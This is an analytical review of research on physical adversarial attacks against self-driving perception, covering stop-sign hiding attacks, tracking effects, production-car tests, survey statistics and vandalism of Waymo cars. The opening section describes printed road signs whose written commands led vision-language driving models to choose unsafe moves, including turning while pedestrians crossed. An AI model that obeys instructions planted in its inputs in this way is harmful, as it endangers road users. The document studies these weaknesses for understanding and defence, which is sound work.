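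| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, new street images | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robotic car, sign on the car in front | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, sign beside the car in front | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL, a smaller model with public parameters, was harder to control. It also made more mistakes without the sign, giving the attacker's answer for a third of the new street images. Adding the sign raised that share by only about 18 percentage points, compared with 80 for GPT-4o. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's better ability to read text. If they are right, a more capable model could be more vulnerable to this attack, unless its developers train it to disregard such signs.

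In the robotic-car test, GPT-4o's explanations mentioned the vehicle ahead and the risk of a collision, but cited the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. In other examples, signs in Spanish, Chinese and a mixture of Spanish and English made DriveLM choose a left turn while pedestrians were crossing. An English-speaking passer-by might not realize what such a sign was for.

The robotic-car figures are the share of individual photographs for which the model gave the wrong answer. *CHAI* reports no collision rate for that car. It tested general-purpose models without special training for driving, and it did not test a production car. A driving system built around such a model could be vulnerable, but the results do not show that any car on sale would follow one of these signs.

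A car cannot ignore all text, because it has to read road signs and may have to follow a handwritten sign held by a construction worker. It also cannot check the identity of everyone who might legitimately direct traffic. Burbano and colleagues suggest filtering suspicious text and training models to resist it, but they did not test either defense. They argue that the car must judge whether an instruction makes sense given the surroundings. In the robotic-car test, GPT-4o recognized the obstacle, so a separate rule against driving into detected objects could have overridden the sign.

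## Whether a fooled model makes the car misbehave

Most published attack success rates come from component-level evaluation, which tests only the output of a single model. System-level evaluation tests how the whole car drives. The two can give different results, because a car can still stop in the right place when its detector is wrong.

Shen and colleagues describe two gaps that an attack has to cross. The first is between the physical change and the model's input, and expectation over transformation is one way to cross it. The second is between the model's error and the car's behavior. If the detector misses a stop sign in one frame but finds it in the next, the car will probably still stop. Lu and colleagues relied on the same point in their 2017 argument about majority voting.

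### What can absorb an error

Tracking protects a car against brief errors. In Shen and colleagues' stop-sign system, the software deletes a tracked sign only after 40 consecutive frames without a detection. If a hiding attack has an independent 90% chance of success in each frame, its chance of succeeding in all 40 frames of a given run is only 1.5%. At 98% per frame, the chance is 45%. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate from *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2020) that even a 98% success rate against the detector may not be enough to affect tracking.

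Braking distance determines where the attack has to work. To prevent any braking, the attacker must erase the track before the planner starts to slow the car. The table shows the effect of the system's braking and its two-second deletion rule at three speeds.

| Speed | Braking distance | Distance covered in two seconds | Where the missed detections must begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 km/h | 3 m | 9 m | 12 m from the sign |
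| 24 km/h | 7 m | 13 m | 20 m from the sign |
| 48 km/h | 26 m | 27 m | 53 m from the sign |

The attacker could instead try to keep the system from opening a track, but would then have to suppress almost every detection of the sign from the moment it comes into view.

If the car's map lists a stop sign, the car can stop even if it fails to detect the sign, and a sign missing from the map may be fake. But road works can change signs before some maps are updated, so a car cannot ignore every sign its map lacks. Other sensors help more with vehicles and pedestrians than with signs, since only the camera can read a sign.

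### Stop-sign attacks in simulation

Shen and colleagues tested three hiding attacks on this system in a driving simulator: *ShapeShifter* and the attacks from *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* and *Seeing isn't Believing*. Five speeds from 16 to 48 km/h, three kinds of weather and three kinds of lighting made 45 combinations, but the published table gives results for at most nine of them per attack.

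*ShapeShifter* hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 meters. Yet the car ran the stop sign only at 16 km/h, in every run, and always stopped at the higher speeds tested. The other two attacks never caused a violation. Shen and colleagues explain that the system had already started tracking the sign from farther away and kept the track until the car stopped. When the system also took the sign's position from a map, the car stopped even at 16 km/h.

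To check the simulator, the researchers drove toward a printed *ShapeShifter* sign 20 times and ran the detector on video of the drives. The detector's confidence rose and fell much as it had in the simulation, with an average correlation of 0.75. This supports the simulated detections, but the researchers did not test whether a real car would brake as the simulated one did.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, used real images in a similar test. They printed full-size altered stop signs, stood them at the roadside and filmed them from 45 to 4 meters away. They then measured how often each of four detectors found the sign in each distance range, and made a simulated car miss the sign at the same rates. The car drove at 40, 48 and 56 km/h, ten times at each speed for each attack, and never ran the stop sign.

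At 48 km/h, the car needed about 15 meters to brake. In one case, the detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames when the car was 20 to 15 meters away, so the system was tracking the sign by the time the car had to brake.

The paper contrasts the absence of violations with component-level success rates of up to 71.2%, but that figure overstates the best attack's effect. It is an average over nine distance ranges, and the detector, YOLO v2, never found even an unaltered sign beyond 20 meters. By the same calculation, an ordinary stop sign would have a "success rate" of about 66%.

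The simulation also dropped detections at random within each distance range. On a real approach, a pattern that works at 12 meters probably still works at 11.5, so missed detections come in runs, and long runs erase a track. Random dropping breaks up these runs, which may make hiding attacks look weaker than they are. Shen and colleagues also dropped detections at random for *Seeing isn't Believing*, but they placed the other two signs directly in the simulated scene, and those attacks mostly failed as well.

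Hiding attacks may still work despite these failures. Wang, Luo and colleagues found that earlier researchers had optimized their attacks for sign sizes that did not match those in a real approach, and had ignored the car's braking and the software that follows the detector. Their own attack, SysAdv, accounted for these factors and raised the rate of stop-sign violations by around 70 percentage points in simulation. Transfer to unfamiliar models is the other practical barrier, and *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists no evidence that SysAdv has overcome it.

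### A speed limit sign that made a Tesla accelerate

A few researchers have shown that a physical change can fool a production car's model and change how the car drives. Tencent Keen Security Lab did this with its lane stickers in 2019, and the security company McAfee did it with a speed limit sign, as it describes in *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020).

McAfee's researchers first made stickers that fooled their own sign classifier, which was connected to a webcam. They then tested the stickers against the Mobileye camera system in a 2016 Tesla Model S and Model X. The camera read a 35 mph sign as 85. The researchers removed stickers one at a time until only a strip of black tape about 5 centimeters long remained, and the camera still read 85. The tape changed the shape of a digit, so the attack no longer depended on a computed pattern. The result is therefore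 stronger evidence that this camera read digits poorly than that adversarial examples transfer to commercial systems.

Tesla's cruise control could adopt the speed limit the camera read. In the driving test, the car began to accelerate toward 85 mph (137 km/h), and the tester braked well before it got there. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reported that both models sped up by 50 miles per hour, which goes further than McAfee's account.

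The attack worked only when the driver switched on cruise control by quickly pulling its lever twice. Fortune (2020) noted that manufacturers were also adding speed limits from maps. McAfee's Steve Povolny told the magazine it was "quite improbable" that attackers would try this before cars were truly autonomous. Neither Tesla nor Mobileye announced plans to fix the existing cameras. Mobileye said newer versions handled such signs, and a 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera was not fooled in testing that McAfee called very limited.

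### Tests on four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested whether published attacks work more generally on cars that people can buy. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the manufacturers, they list five candidates, made by Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai, but don't say which four they tested. One car recognized only stop signs, two only speed limit signs, and one both.

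The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the commercial sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This seems too high, because it counts every car sold by all five brands, which assumes that each brand uses the same system in all its models.

The researchers chose three hiding attacks that had already worked on unfamiliar models in physical tests, and computed each one on two public detectors. The four cars had five sign-reading functions in total, which made 30 combinations of attack, detector and function. The researchers tried each combination three times, driving toward the sign at 8 km/h on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display a stop sign before passing it, or a speed limit when passing it.

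| Attack | Transfer success rate in the original paper | Combinations tested | Combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* | 18.9% | 10 | 1 |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 46.1% | 10 | 1 |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) | 89.8% | 10 | 0 |

Both successful attacks hid a stop sign from the car that recognized both kinds of sign, and each worked in all three runs. The same car read every altered speed limit sign correctly. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* had reported success against a commercial car of an unnamed model, but its attack failed on all four cars tested.

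The two averages are not quite comparable, because earlier papers generally counted video frames and the car tests counted whole approaches. Three runs are also too few to estimate the success rate of any single combination precisely. An attack that works 37% of the time would succeed in all three runs about 5% of the time, and one that works 63% of the time would fail in all three equally often. The overall result is more reliable because so many combinations failed.

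The researchers recorded only what the cars displayed. A car that failed to show a stop sign on its dashboard would not necessarily drive through the intersection, because the driver can still see the sign. The signs were temporary and were not on any map, so map data could not have caused the failures.

### Spatial memorization

Wang, Xie and colleagues suspected that part of the explanation was how long the cars kept a detected sign in memory. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after a minute in every run, and cleared it only after passing its location. The researchers call this design spatial memorization. Ordinary tracking typically keeps an object for no more than three seconds after last detecting it.

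A hiding attack against such a car has to work every time the car could detect the sign. An appearing attack has to work only once. To express this, the researchers divide the distance $d$ at which the model normally detects a sign into $n$ segments, and measure the share of frames in which the attack succeeds in each segment $i$. If the car travels at speed $v$ and needs to detect a sign for time $t$ to memorize it, the approach contains $d/(vt)$ opportunities to do so. The success rates for a whole approach are then

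$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(f_{\text{HA}}^{\,i}\big)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

for a hiding attack and

$$\text{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-f_{\text{AA}}^{\,i}\big)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

for an appearing attack. Here $f_{\text{HA}}^{\,i}$ and $f_{\text{AA}}^{\,i}$ are the frame success rates in segment $i$. If both are 50% throughout and there are five opportunities, the hiding attack succeeds in 3% of approaches and the appearing attack in 97%.

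The researchers applied the hiding formula to new measurements of the three attacks. The transfer figures are averages over six detectors that the researchers had not used to compute the patterns.

| Attack | White-box, average over frames | White-box, SysHA | Transfer, average over frames | Transfer, SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
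| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The formula multiplies the segments together, so a hiding attack that is weak in one segment scores low overall. In the white-box test, *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* hid the sign in 88.9% of frames within 5 meters but in only 3.1% between 15 and 20 meters. The appearing attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* scored much higher under the new measure, at 87.6% in the white-box test and 64.2% in the transfer test.

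These figures depend heavily on $t$, which the researchers did not know. Their parking test showed that one second was long enough for the car to memorize a sign, but a shorter time might also have been. For a hiding attack that succeeds in 90% of frames over a 30-meter approach at 48 km/h, SysHA is 79% if the car needs a full second, but 1% if it needs only a single frame (a twentieth of a second). The researchers averaged their results over this range and over three driving speeds.

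The car's speed also affects whether an attack succeeds. Driving slowly helped the attacker in Shen and colleagues' system, which deletes a sign after two seconds, but it helps a car with spatial memorization because the car has more time to detect the sign. With a memorization time of one second, the same 90% attack would succeed in 24% of 30-meter approaches at 8 km/h and in 80% at 50 km/h. By the researchers' formula, their slow tests on the parking roof may have understated how often the attacks would succeed at road speed.

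Spatial memorization doesn't fit the car results neatly either. The one car without it resisted all six attacks, and the car that two attacks fooled did have it. The researchers call it a possible major factor, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. Attacks may also have failed because the cars' detectors differed too much from the public models the researchers used to compute the patterns.

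### How many frames have to fail

An attack's success rate per frame can overstate or understate its effect on the car. Suppose a car records 30 useful frames of a sign as it passes, the attack succeeds or fails independently in each frame, and one detection is enough for the car to react. A hiding attack that succeeds in 95% of frames hides the sign throughout only 21% of passes, because $0.95^{30}=0.21$. An appearing attack that succeeds in 5% of frames succeeds at least once in 79% of passes. To hide the sign throughout 95% of passes, the attacker would need a frame success rate of 99.8%.

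However, the frames are not really independent, because consecutive frames show nearly the same view in nearly the same light. At the extreme, the attack would work in either all 30 frames or none. A real system may also require several detections before it reacts, as Shen and colleagues' system does.

| Assumption | Hiding attack, 95% of frames | Appearing attack, 5% of frames |
|---|---|---|
| One detection is enough, frames independent | Succeeds in 21% of passes | Succeeds in 79% of passes |
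| Four detections needed, frames independent | Succeeds in 94% of passes | Succeeds in 6% of passes |
| All frames in a pass succeed or fail together | Succeeds in 95% of passes | Succeeds in 5% of passes |

The advantage of appearing attacks therefore depends on the car's rule for accepting a detection. A developer who requires more detections makes false signs harder to create but real signs easier to hide. If the car memorizes a sign after one detection, a defense against hiding has to work only once per approach, while a defense against false signs has to work every time.

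### When an error reaches the controls

In a 2025 study, Zhang and colleagues extended this analysis to other sensors and to the modules that follow detection. They examined 121 papers and drew a diagram for each attack, showing how an error passes from module to module and what must be true at each step. The table gives their conditions for four kinds of attack.

| Attack | How consistent the error must be | Other conditions | Result |
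|---|---|---|---|
| Patch that hides or changes a traffic sign | Nearly every frame | The car has no map data for the sign, and the sign matters in that situation | Traffic violation |
| Patch that shifts a tracked object | Some frames, but the shift must be precise | The car relies on the camera alone | Braking or collision |
| False object in the LiDAR data | Some frames | The LiDAR outweighs the other sensors, and the object is close | Braking |
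| Real object removed from the LiDAR data | Nearly every frame | The LiDAR outweighs the other sensors, and the object is close | Collision |

The LiDAR rows show the same asymmetry between hiding and appearing attacks. A false object needs to appear in only some frames, because tracking fills the gaps, while a real object has to stay hidden in nearly all of them. The study counts an attack as consistent only if it succeeds in at least 90% of frames.

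An error can become more dangerous when the car predicts how objects will move. For example, a distant false object may seem to be moving into the car's path. To cause this, an attacker has to make the error change over time in a believable way, which is harder than creating a stationary false point.

Zhang and colleagues' diagrams show which routes are possible but not how likely they are. Two experts drew each diagram by hand and settled their differences by discussion. The study also leaves out end-to-end driving models, which have no separate tracking module to filter out brief errors.

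### Why a low average can still matter

The success rate of 6.67% covers four cars that responded very differently. Three resisted every attack, and the fourth missed the stop sign in every run with two of the six altered versions. An attacker could rent a car of the fourth model, find out which version works and then wait for another car of that model. If the cars share software, a success in private makes success on the road much more likely.

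The risk also depends on how many cars pass. If an attack on a stop sign worked in one pass out of 1,000, and 5,000 vulnerable cars passed each day, about five would miss the sign daily. Most would not crash, because a collision also requires cross traffic at the wrong moment and, if the car has a driver, a driver who doesn't notice the sign. But a single collision can kill someone, so even a rare failure can be unacceptable.

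## How the research literature grew

Research on attacks against self-driving software grew from one paper in 2017 to 26 in 2021, according to Shen and colleagues' 2022 survey, which covers 53 papers in all.

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1 | 3 | 4 | 19 | 26 |

They describe the growth after 2019 as exponential. The yearly count grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year on average, but more than half of the increase came in 2020, and the count rose only 37% in 2021. Five yearly counts are too few to tell exponential growth from a single jump.

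The researchers went through everything that leading conferences in security, computer vision, machine learning, AI and robotics published from 2017 to 2021, then added a few well-known papers from elsewhere. An attack qualified only if its designers had addressed how an attacker could carry it out against a self-driving system. This excluded purely digital changes to images and attacks on general image classifiers. The researchers also included defenses designed to counter such physical attacks on self-driving systems. Of the 53 papers, 48 presented new attacks and 8 presented defenses, so 3 did both.

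The 2017 start date partly reflects the choice of search period, which excludes the sensor attacks of 2015 and 2016. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) also begins in 2017, on the grounds that research gained momentum after that year.

### Why the totals do not form a curve

In two later surveys covering longer periods, Chakraborty and Chen found 56 papers from 2017 to 2023, and Khan and colleagues kept 48 of 124 candidates, all from 2019 to 2025. Comparing totals across the surveys is not a reliable measure of growth. It would imply that researchers published only three papers in 2022 and 2023 combined, and that the average fell from about 11 papers a year in the first survey to 7 in the last.

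The totals differ because the surveys counted different things. Chakraborty and Chen included only physical attacks on perception, leaving out the defenses, malware and localization attacks covered in the earlier survey. Khan and colleagues searched databases by keyword and followed citations backward and forward from the papers they found. They included Komissarov's 2021 radar paper, which is missing from Shen and colleagues' list even though it falls within that survey's search period. Adding the totals together would count some papers more than once, including both studies of fake lane markings.

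The number of papers covered varies widely, even among surveys from the same year. In *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World* (2024), Chi, Msahli and colleagues compared their collection of 51 attacks with earlier surveys. They counted between 5 and 16 relevant papers in each of four surveys from 2021. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (2022), which covers all of computer vision, has a similar table in its revised version. It gives figures of 5 and 34 for two surveys from 2021, and a total of 151 for itself by 2025. Part of the increase must come from new research, but a survey devoted to physical attacks will also include more of them than a general one.

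*Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025) comes closest to a later count that uses one method throughout. It started with 1,041 records, kept 237 papers, and sorted old and new papers into the same categories. Of the papers specifically about autonomous systems, 15 date from before 2020 and 64 from 2020 to May 2025. Papers on attacks rose from 2 to 17. Of the papers on computer vision in general, 87 were from the earlier period and 71 from the later one.

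This supports the view that interest in autonomous systems rose sharply after 2019. But the review also covers robots and digital attacks, and it cannot show whether the yearly count kept rising after 2021 because it has only two periods.

### What the papers studied

More than 86% of the work in Shen and colleagues' survey concerned perception. The table compares the targets in that survey with those in Khan and colleagues' survey, which was limited to perception from the start.

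| Target | Shen and colleagues, 2022 | Khan and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 60.0% | 17 of 48 papers (35%) |
| LiDAR | 21.5% | 17 of 48 (35%) |
| Radar or sensor fusion | About 5% | 14 of 48 (29%) |
| Other parts of the driving system | Just under 14% | Not counted separately |

The camera's share seems to have fallen, but the search method explains at least some of the difference. Khan and colleagues searched for "LiDAR spoofing", "radar spoofing" and "multi-sensor fusion", which would bring in more papers on those subjects. There has also been real growth. Three of their seven fusion papers seem to be the same ones the 2022 survey lists, and at least two of the others date from 2024.

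Khan and colleagues also recorded where each attack enters the system. Of the 48 papers, 41 covered attacks on the sensor input, 7 on the processing that follows and 6 on the fusion step, with some papers in more than one group. One processing attack slows down object tracking. The emphasis on input is unsurprising, since someone without access to the car's computers can reach the later stages only through the sensors.

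It is harder to say whether researchers now assume that attackers know less. In the 2022 survey, 36 of 54 attacks (66.7%) were white-box, 13 were gray-box and 5 were black-box. All but one of the gray-box and black-box attacks came from the survey's last two years, which suggests a change. Two years later, Chi and colleagues described their whole subject as black-box attacks, but they seem to use the term differently. They start from carmakers keeping their models secret, whereas Shen and colleagues classified each attack by what its designers assumed the attacker knew. The apparent rise from 5 black-box attacks to 51 is therefore weak evidence of a change in researchers' assumptions.

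Khan and colleagues conclude that LiDAR attacks rely on white-box assumptions, and list a LiDAR spoofing study by Sato and colleagues as an example. This label is also questionable, because that team's high-frequency removal attack works without predicting when the LiDAR will fire.

Only 16 of the 63 table entries (25.4%) in the 2022 survey included a system-level test. There are more entries than papers because some papers attacked several targets or also proposed a defense. For attacks on camera-based object detection, the most studied target, the share with a system-level test was 7.4%. Shen and colleagues contrast this with security research on drones, where every attack paper in a comparable survey tested the whole system.

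Khan and colleagues counted 15 papers with real-world tests, or 31%, but a real-world test does not necessarily cover the whole driving system. It may only run a detector on photographs of a printed sign, while a simulated drive can test the whole system without any physical object. The search for the first version of *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* started with 8,831 papers and ended with 19, another indication of how rare system-level work remained.

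Researchers have begun to address the problem directly. In 2023, Wang, Luo and colleagues tested how published attacks affect a simulated car's driving, and a related team tested production cars the following year. Another gap has been partly filled. Shen and colleagues found no attacks on planning or prediction, but *Too Afraid to Drive* presented attacks on planners in 2022. One paper is enough to change a count of zero, but a change in percentages between two surveys is meaningful only if both counted in the same way.

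The same caution applies to counts of defense papers. The 2022 survey included eight, or 14.3% of its entries, compared with 49% in drone security. Only three of the eight tested the defense against an attacker who knew about it and tried to get around it. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues list 32 defense papers and 17 attack papers on autonomous systems since 2020. This may not show a shift toward defense research, because evaluating defenses was one of their main aims and both categories include surveys and benchmarks.

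### The order of targets

Researchers began with road signs, which were the easiest target to test. A sign is flat, a printer can reproduce it, and public detectors and collections of sign photographs already existed.

Attacks on LiDAR perception followed in 2019. Cao, Zhou and colleagues needed a way to inject false points and a detector to attack. Shin and colleagues had published the details of their 2017 LiDAR experiment, which, according to Shen and colleagues, let other groups reproduce and build on it. Baidu had made its Apollo driving software public, so the detector was available too.

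In the same year, Tencent's lab steered a Tesla with road stickers, after gaining access to the car's computer. University researchers could more easily study OpenPilot because it is open source, and Sato, Shen and colleagues used it for their study of dirty-road patches.

The 2022 survey's earliest listed papers on attacking radar and camera-LiDAR fusion date from 2021. Yan and colleagues had already spoofed a Tesla's radar in 2016, but the later work traced how the false echoes led driving software to report an obstacle. Researchers studying fusion could again use Apollo, along with public datasets such as nuScenes that contain camera images and LiDAR points from the same drives.

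Simulators made it affordable to study how an error affects driving. Shen and colleagues put the price of a self-driving research vehicle at about $250,000, more than most university groups can afford. Chi and colleagues point out that simulators and open driving software cost less than a Tesla and allow many more trials. Cheaper sensors may also have helped, but the surveys contain little evidence of this. In 2024, Chi and colleagues still considered the price of LiDAR an obstacle to its wider use.

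Security conferences published a wider range of physical methods than computer vision conferences did. Of the 15 works in the 2022 survey that attacked sensors directly, 12 appeared at security conferences. AutoSec, a workshop on vehicle security, published an attack on traffic-light recognition in 2021. Khan and colleagues still see a shortage of venues that bring together experts in signal processing, machine learning and automotive engineering. They think this is one reason so few teams attack several sensors at once.

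Vision-language models became a target only after researchers had built driving systems around them. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues cite several such systems from 2024, including DriveVLM and CarLLaVA. In 2025, Burbano and colleagues published an attack that used printed commands.

In their 2026 survey, Gupta and Passerone add attacks on bird's-eye-view detectors, which combine images from several cameras into a view of the road from above. One of these, SABER, places specially designed objects near a vehicle instead of altering the vehicle. They also describe AdvRoad, which uses posters that blend into the road surface to make camera-based 3D detectors report objects that do not exist.

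Apollo and OpenPilot appear in so many studies partly because researchers can download and modify them, which they cannot do with Waymo's software. The number of published attacks on each system therefore does not show which is safer.

### Published successes and unpublished failures

Researchers have more reason to write up a successful attack than a failed one, and conferences have more reason to accept the paper. Suppose 50 teams each try a different attack on a production car and five succeed. If only those five publish, readers won't see the 90% of attempts that failed. The number of papers on an attack therefore measures how much attention researchers have given it, but is weak evidence of how dangerous it is.

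Some surveys deliberately include only successful attacks. Chi and colleagues, for example, covered only attacks that had worked in the physical world. That makes sense for a catalog of methods, but the collection can't be used to estimate how often such attacks fail.

Failures do get published when they contradict a well-known claim. Examples are Lu and colleagues' stop-sign tests of 2017 and the production-car tests of 2024, in which 28 of 30 combinations failed. The low success rate in the 2024 tests would be expected if earlier papers had reported mainly the attacks that worked, but it could have other causes.

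Another failure is easy to miss because it is reported in an appendix. Shen and colleagues rebuilt three stop-sign attacks for their simulator, and two came close to the original results. *ShapeShifter* succeeded at 12 of 15 combinations of distance and angle, compared with 11 in the original paper, and the sticker attack on YOLO v2 hid the sign in 66.4% of frames, compared with 63.5%. Shen and colleagues could not match the published results of *Seeing isn't Believing*, whose code was not public, so they used its reported success rates instead. The rebuilt version may have lacked some unpublished detail, so this does not show that the original results were wrong.

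Such checks are often difficult. Of the 34 security conference papers in the 2022 survey, only seven came with public code, including just one of the 12 that attacked sensors directly. More than half of the computer vision and machine learning papers had public code. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the custom hardware that sensor attacks require, which is harder to share than software.

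The literature may also understate some dangers. A carmaker that finds a weakness in its own vehicles has little reason to publish it, and a type of attack may be missing from the surveys because few academics have the equipment to test it. Khan and colleagues, for example, found hardly any work on whether radar attacks can disrupt lane detection, and warn against taking such gaps as evidence that an attack is impossible.

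## What people have done to self-driving cars on public roads

Outside research, people have slashed self-driving cars' tires, set the cars on fire, trapped them with traffic cones and summoned dozens of them to one dead-end street. None of these acts required an optimized pattern or a false sensor signal. Nearly all the cases below involve Waymo, and incidents involving other companies or in other countries may differ.

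### Damage to the vehicle

Waymo began testing its vans in Chandler, Arizona, in 2017, with employees on board. By the start of 2019, police had counted at least 21 attacks, according to KTAR News' *Waymo drivers coming under physical attack in Phoenix area* (2019). People threw rocks, slashed tires and threatened the employees with knives and a pipe. Waymo said only a handful of incidents had merited a report to the police.

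In August 2018, a man confronted one of the vans with a handgun. He told police that he "despises and hates" the cars and mentioned an Uber test car that had killed a pedestrian in nearby Tempe that March, according to The Truth About Cars' *Guns, Drunks, and Rage* (2018). The van's camera helped police identify him. Arkansas Online reported that other residents complained to city officials about safety and possible job losses.

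The attacks in San Francisco and Los Angeles did more damage, but the motives are less clear. On February 10, 2024, during Lunar New Year celebrations in San Francisco's Chinatown, a crowd surrounded an empty Waymo car, smashed its windows and threw a firework inside. The car burned, but nobody was hurt (Los Angeles Times, *Robotaxi vandalized, set ablaze in San Francisco's Chinatown*, 2024). One witness told ABC7 that the crowd acted "for really no reason at all" (*Waymo car set on fire, vandalized in San Francisco's Chinatown, video shows*, 2024). Local News Matters (2024) reported that police identified a 14-year-old suspect and searched his home, and that prosecutors filed charges.

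On June 8, 2025, people burned five Waymo cars in Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids (CBS News, *Waymo suspends car service in downtown Los Angeles*, 2025). A Waymo spokesman said passengers had left the cars before the attacks and no riders or employees were hurt (Fortune, 2025). Waymo did not think the protests were about the company in particular (Claims Journal, *Waymo Halts LA Service After Cars Destroyed During Protests*, 2025). People also burned rental scooters that day, which supports this view. Waymo temporarily stopped its cars from driving into downtown Los Angeles (404 Media, 2025) and suspended service in part of San Francisco (SiliconANGLE, *After cars destroyed in protests, Waymo suspends operations in parts of LA*, 2025).

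Prosecutors also charged one man with 17 counts of vandalism for incidents over three days in June 2024 in San Francisco's Tenderloin district, and the cars' cameras recorded each one, according to CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing 17 Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco's Tenderloin*. He pleaded not guilty.

Some of the alleged vandalism affected the sensors. SVDaily's *Man Charged With Vandalizing Waymo Vehicles* (2025) describes charges against another San Francisco man over four incidents in July and August 2025. He allegedly put a cone on one car's roof sensors, damaged the top sensor of another, and stomped in the windshield of a third while a passenger was inside. In July 2026, a man climbed onto a Waymo car at an intersection in East Hollywood, Los Angeles, and pulled pieces off its LiDAR. Police arrested him on suspicion of vandalism, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shirtless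 man arrested after police say he climbed, vandalized a Waymo* (2026). The Times says this happened on a Sunday, while MyNewsLA's *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) says Saturday.

Breaking a LiDAR sensor deprives the car of data but doesn't let the attacker control what the car perceives instead. A broken sensor should also be much easier for the car to detect than a false echo.

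### Obstruction that exploits caution

In an early case in Chandler, police warned a man who had repeatedly tried to run a Waymo van off the road with his Jeep, according to Phoenix New Times. His wife said he found it entertaining to brake hard in front of the vans.

In 2023, members of an anonymous San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel began disabling driverless taxis by placing a traffic cone on the hood. The car stayed where it was until someone removed the cone. KQED reported that they had done this dozens of times within a few months. The group objected to companies using the city as a testing ground, and complained that the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles. It called for a "Week of Cone" in July, when California's utilities regulator was about to decide whether Waymo and Cruise could expand their services. The group told people to choose empty cars, according to Fortune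 (2023).

The cones did not damage the cars, but the companies had to send out technicians, according to The Truth About Cars' *SF Residents Disable Autonomous Vehicles With Traffic Cones*. Waymo called the protest vandalism and said it would notify the police. Cruise defended its service by citing free rides for late-night workers, as KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* reported.

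Journalists disagreed about why the cones worked. Mission Local wrote that the cars treated a cone as a sure sign of an emergency. Guide Auto Web's *Self-Driving Car Opponents Have a New Weapon* claimed that the cone kept the cameras and LiDAR on the roof from working properly. Waymo supported neither explanation and said the activists misunderstood how its cars operate.

The first explanation seems more likely, partly because in a later case in Denver the cones stood on the road around the cars, where they could hardly have blocked the roof sensors. A car can usually steer around a cone on the road, but a cone on the hood moves with the car and stays in front of it. If the planner rejects any path toward a cone, it has no acceptable path left.

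The method needs no optimized pattern because the activist exploits the car's response to a cone. The detector can be correct, since there really is a cone in front of the car. Researchers had stopped simulated cars in much the same way with roadside boxes and bicycles. One of the researchers pointed out in CleanTechnica's *UCI Researchers* (2022) that a car cannot distinguish an object left on purpose from one that is there by accident. Ignoring cones would be dangerous, because most of them mark a real hazard.

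A stopped car can also endanger other people. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a paper on how automated cars should behave when they cannot continue safely, describes cases where stopped vehicles delayed emergency responders. A protester who immobilizes an empty car in a traffic lane could also delay them.

When Waymo launched its driverless service in Denver in September 2026, a man began stopping his car in front of its vehicles, surrounding them with cones and throwing eggs at them. A Waymo investigator told police of about 30 such incidents, according to Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*. At least one car had a passenger, who said he felt safe inside.

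The man's motive is unknown. His car belonged to a company that leases vehicles to Lyft drivers, which led Jalopnik to suggest that he resented the competition. Waymo sought charges in seven cases, but the district attorney's office initially considered the eggings a civil matter because they caused no damage. The office later began collecting evidence of possible damage, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*.

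Accounts of the cost differ widely. Attack of the Fanboy puts the total at about $2,000, while Cuthbertson, in *Man accused of 'trapping' Waymos and pelting them with eggs*, gives $800 to $2,000 per vehicle. If Waymo had every car cleaned after each of the 30 incidents, the total at that rate would be at least $24,000.

### Abuse of the ride service

In July 2025, Riley Walz, a software engineer known for pranks, organized about 50 people to order Waymo cars at the same time. They met at dusk on what he called San Francisco's longest dead-end street, near Coit Tower, and dozens of cars lined up bumper to bumper (Hoodline, 2025). Walz made the stunt public that October (Bedigan, 2025).

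Nobody got in. The cars left after about ten minutes, and each unused booking incurred a $5 fee, according to DM News' *Tech Prankster Orders 50 Robotaxis in 'World's First Waymo DDOS' Stunt*. Fortune (2026) reported that Waymo disabled rides until the next morning.

Walz called the prank a "DDOS", short for distributed denial of service, a cyberattack that overwhelms a computer system with requests from many sources. The comparison is apt, although his group made ordinary bookings through the app and did not have to break into anything. The cars drove where they were asked to go. Better perception would not have prevented the prank, but Waymo could limit how many cars it sends to one street.

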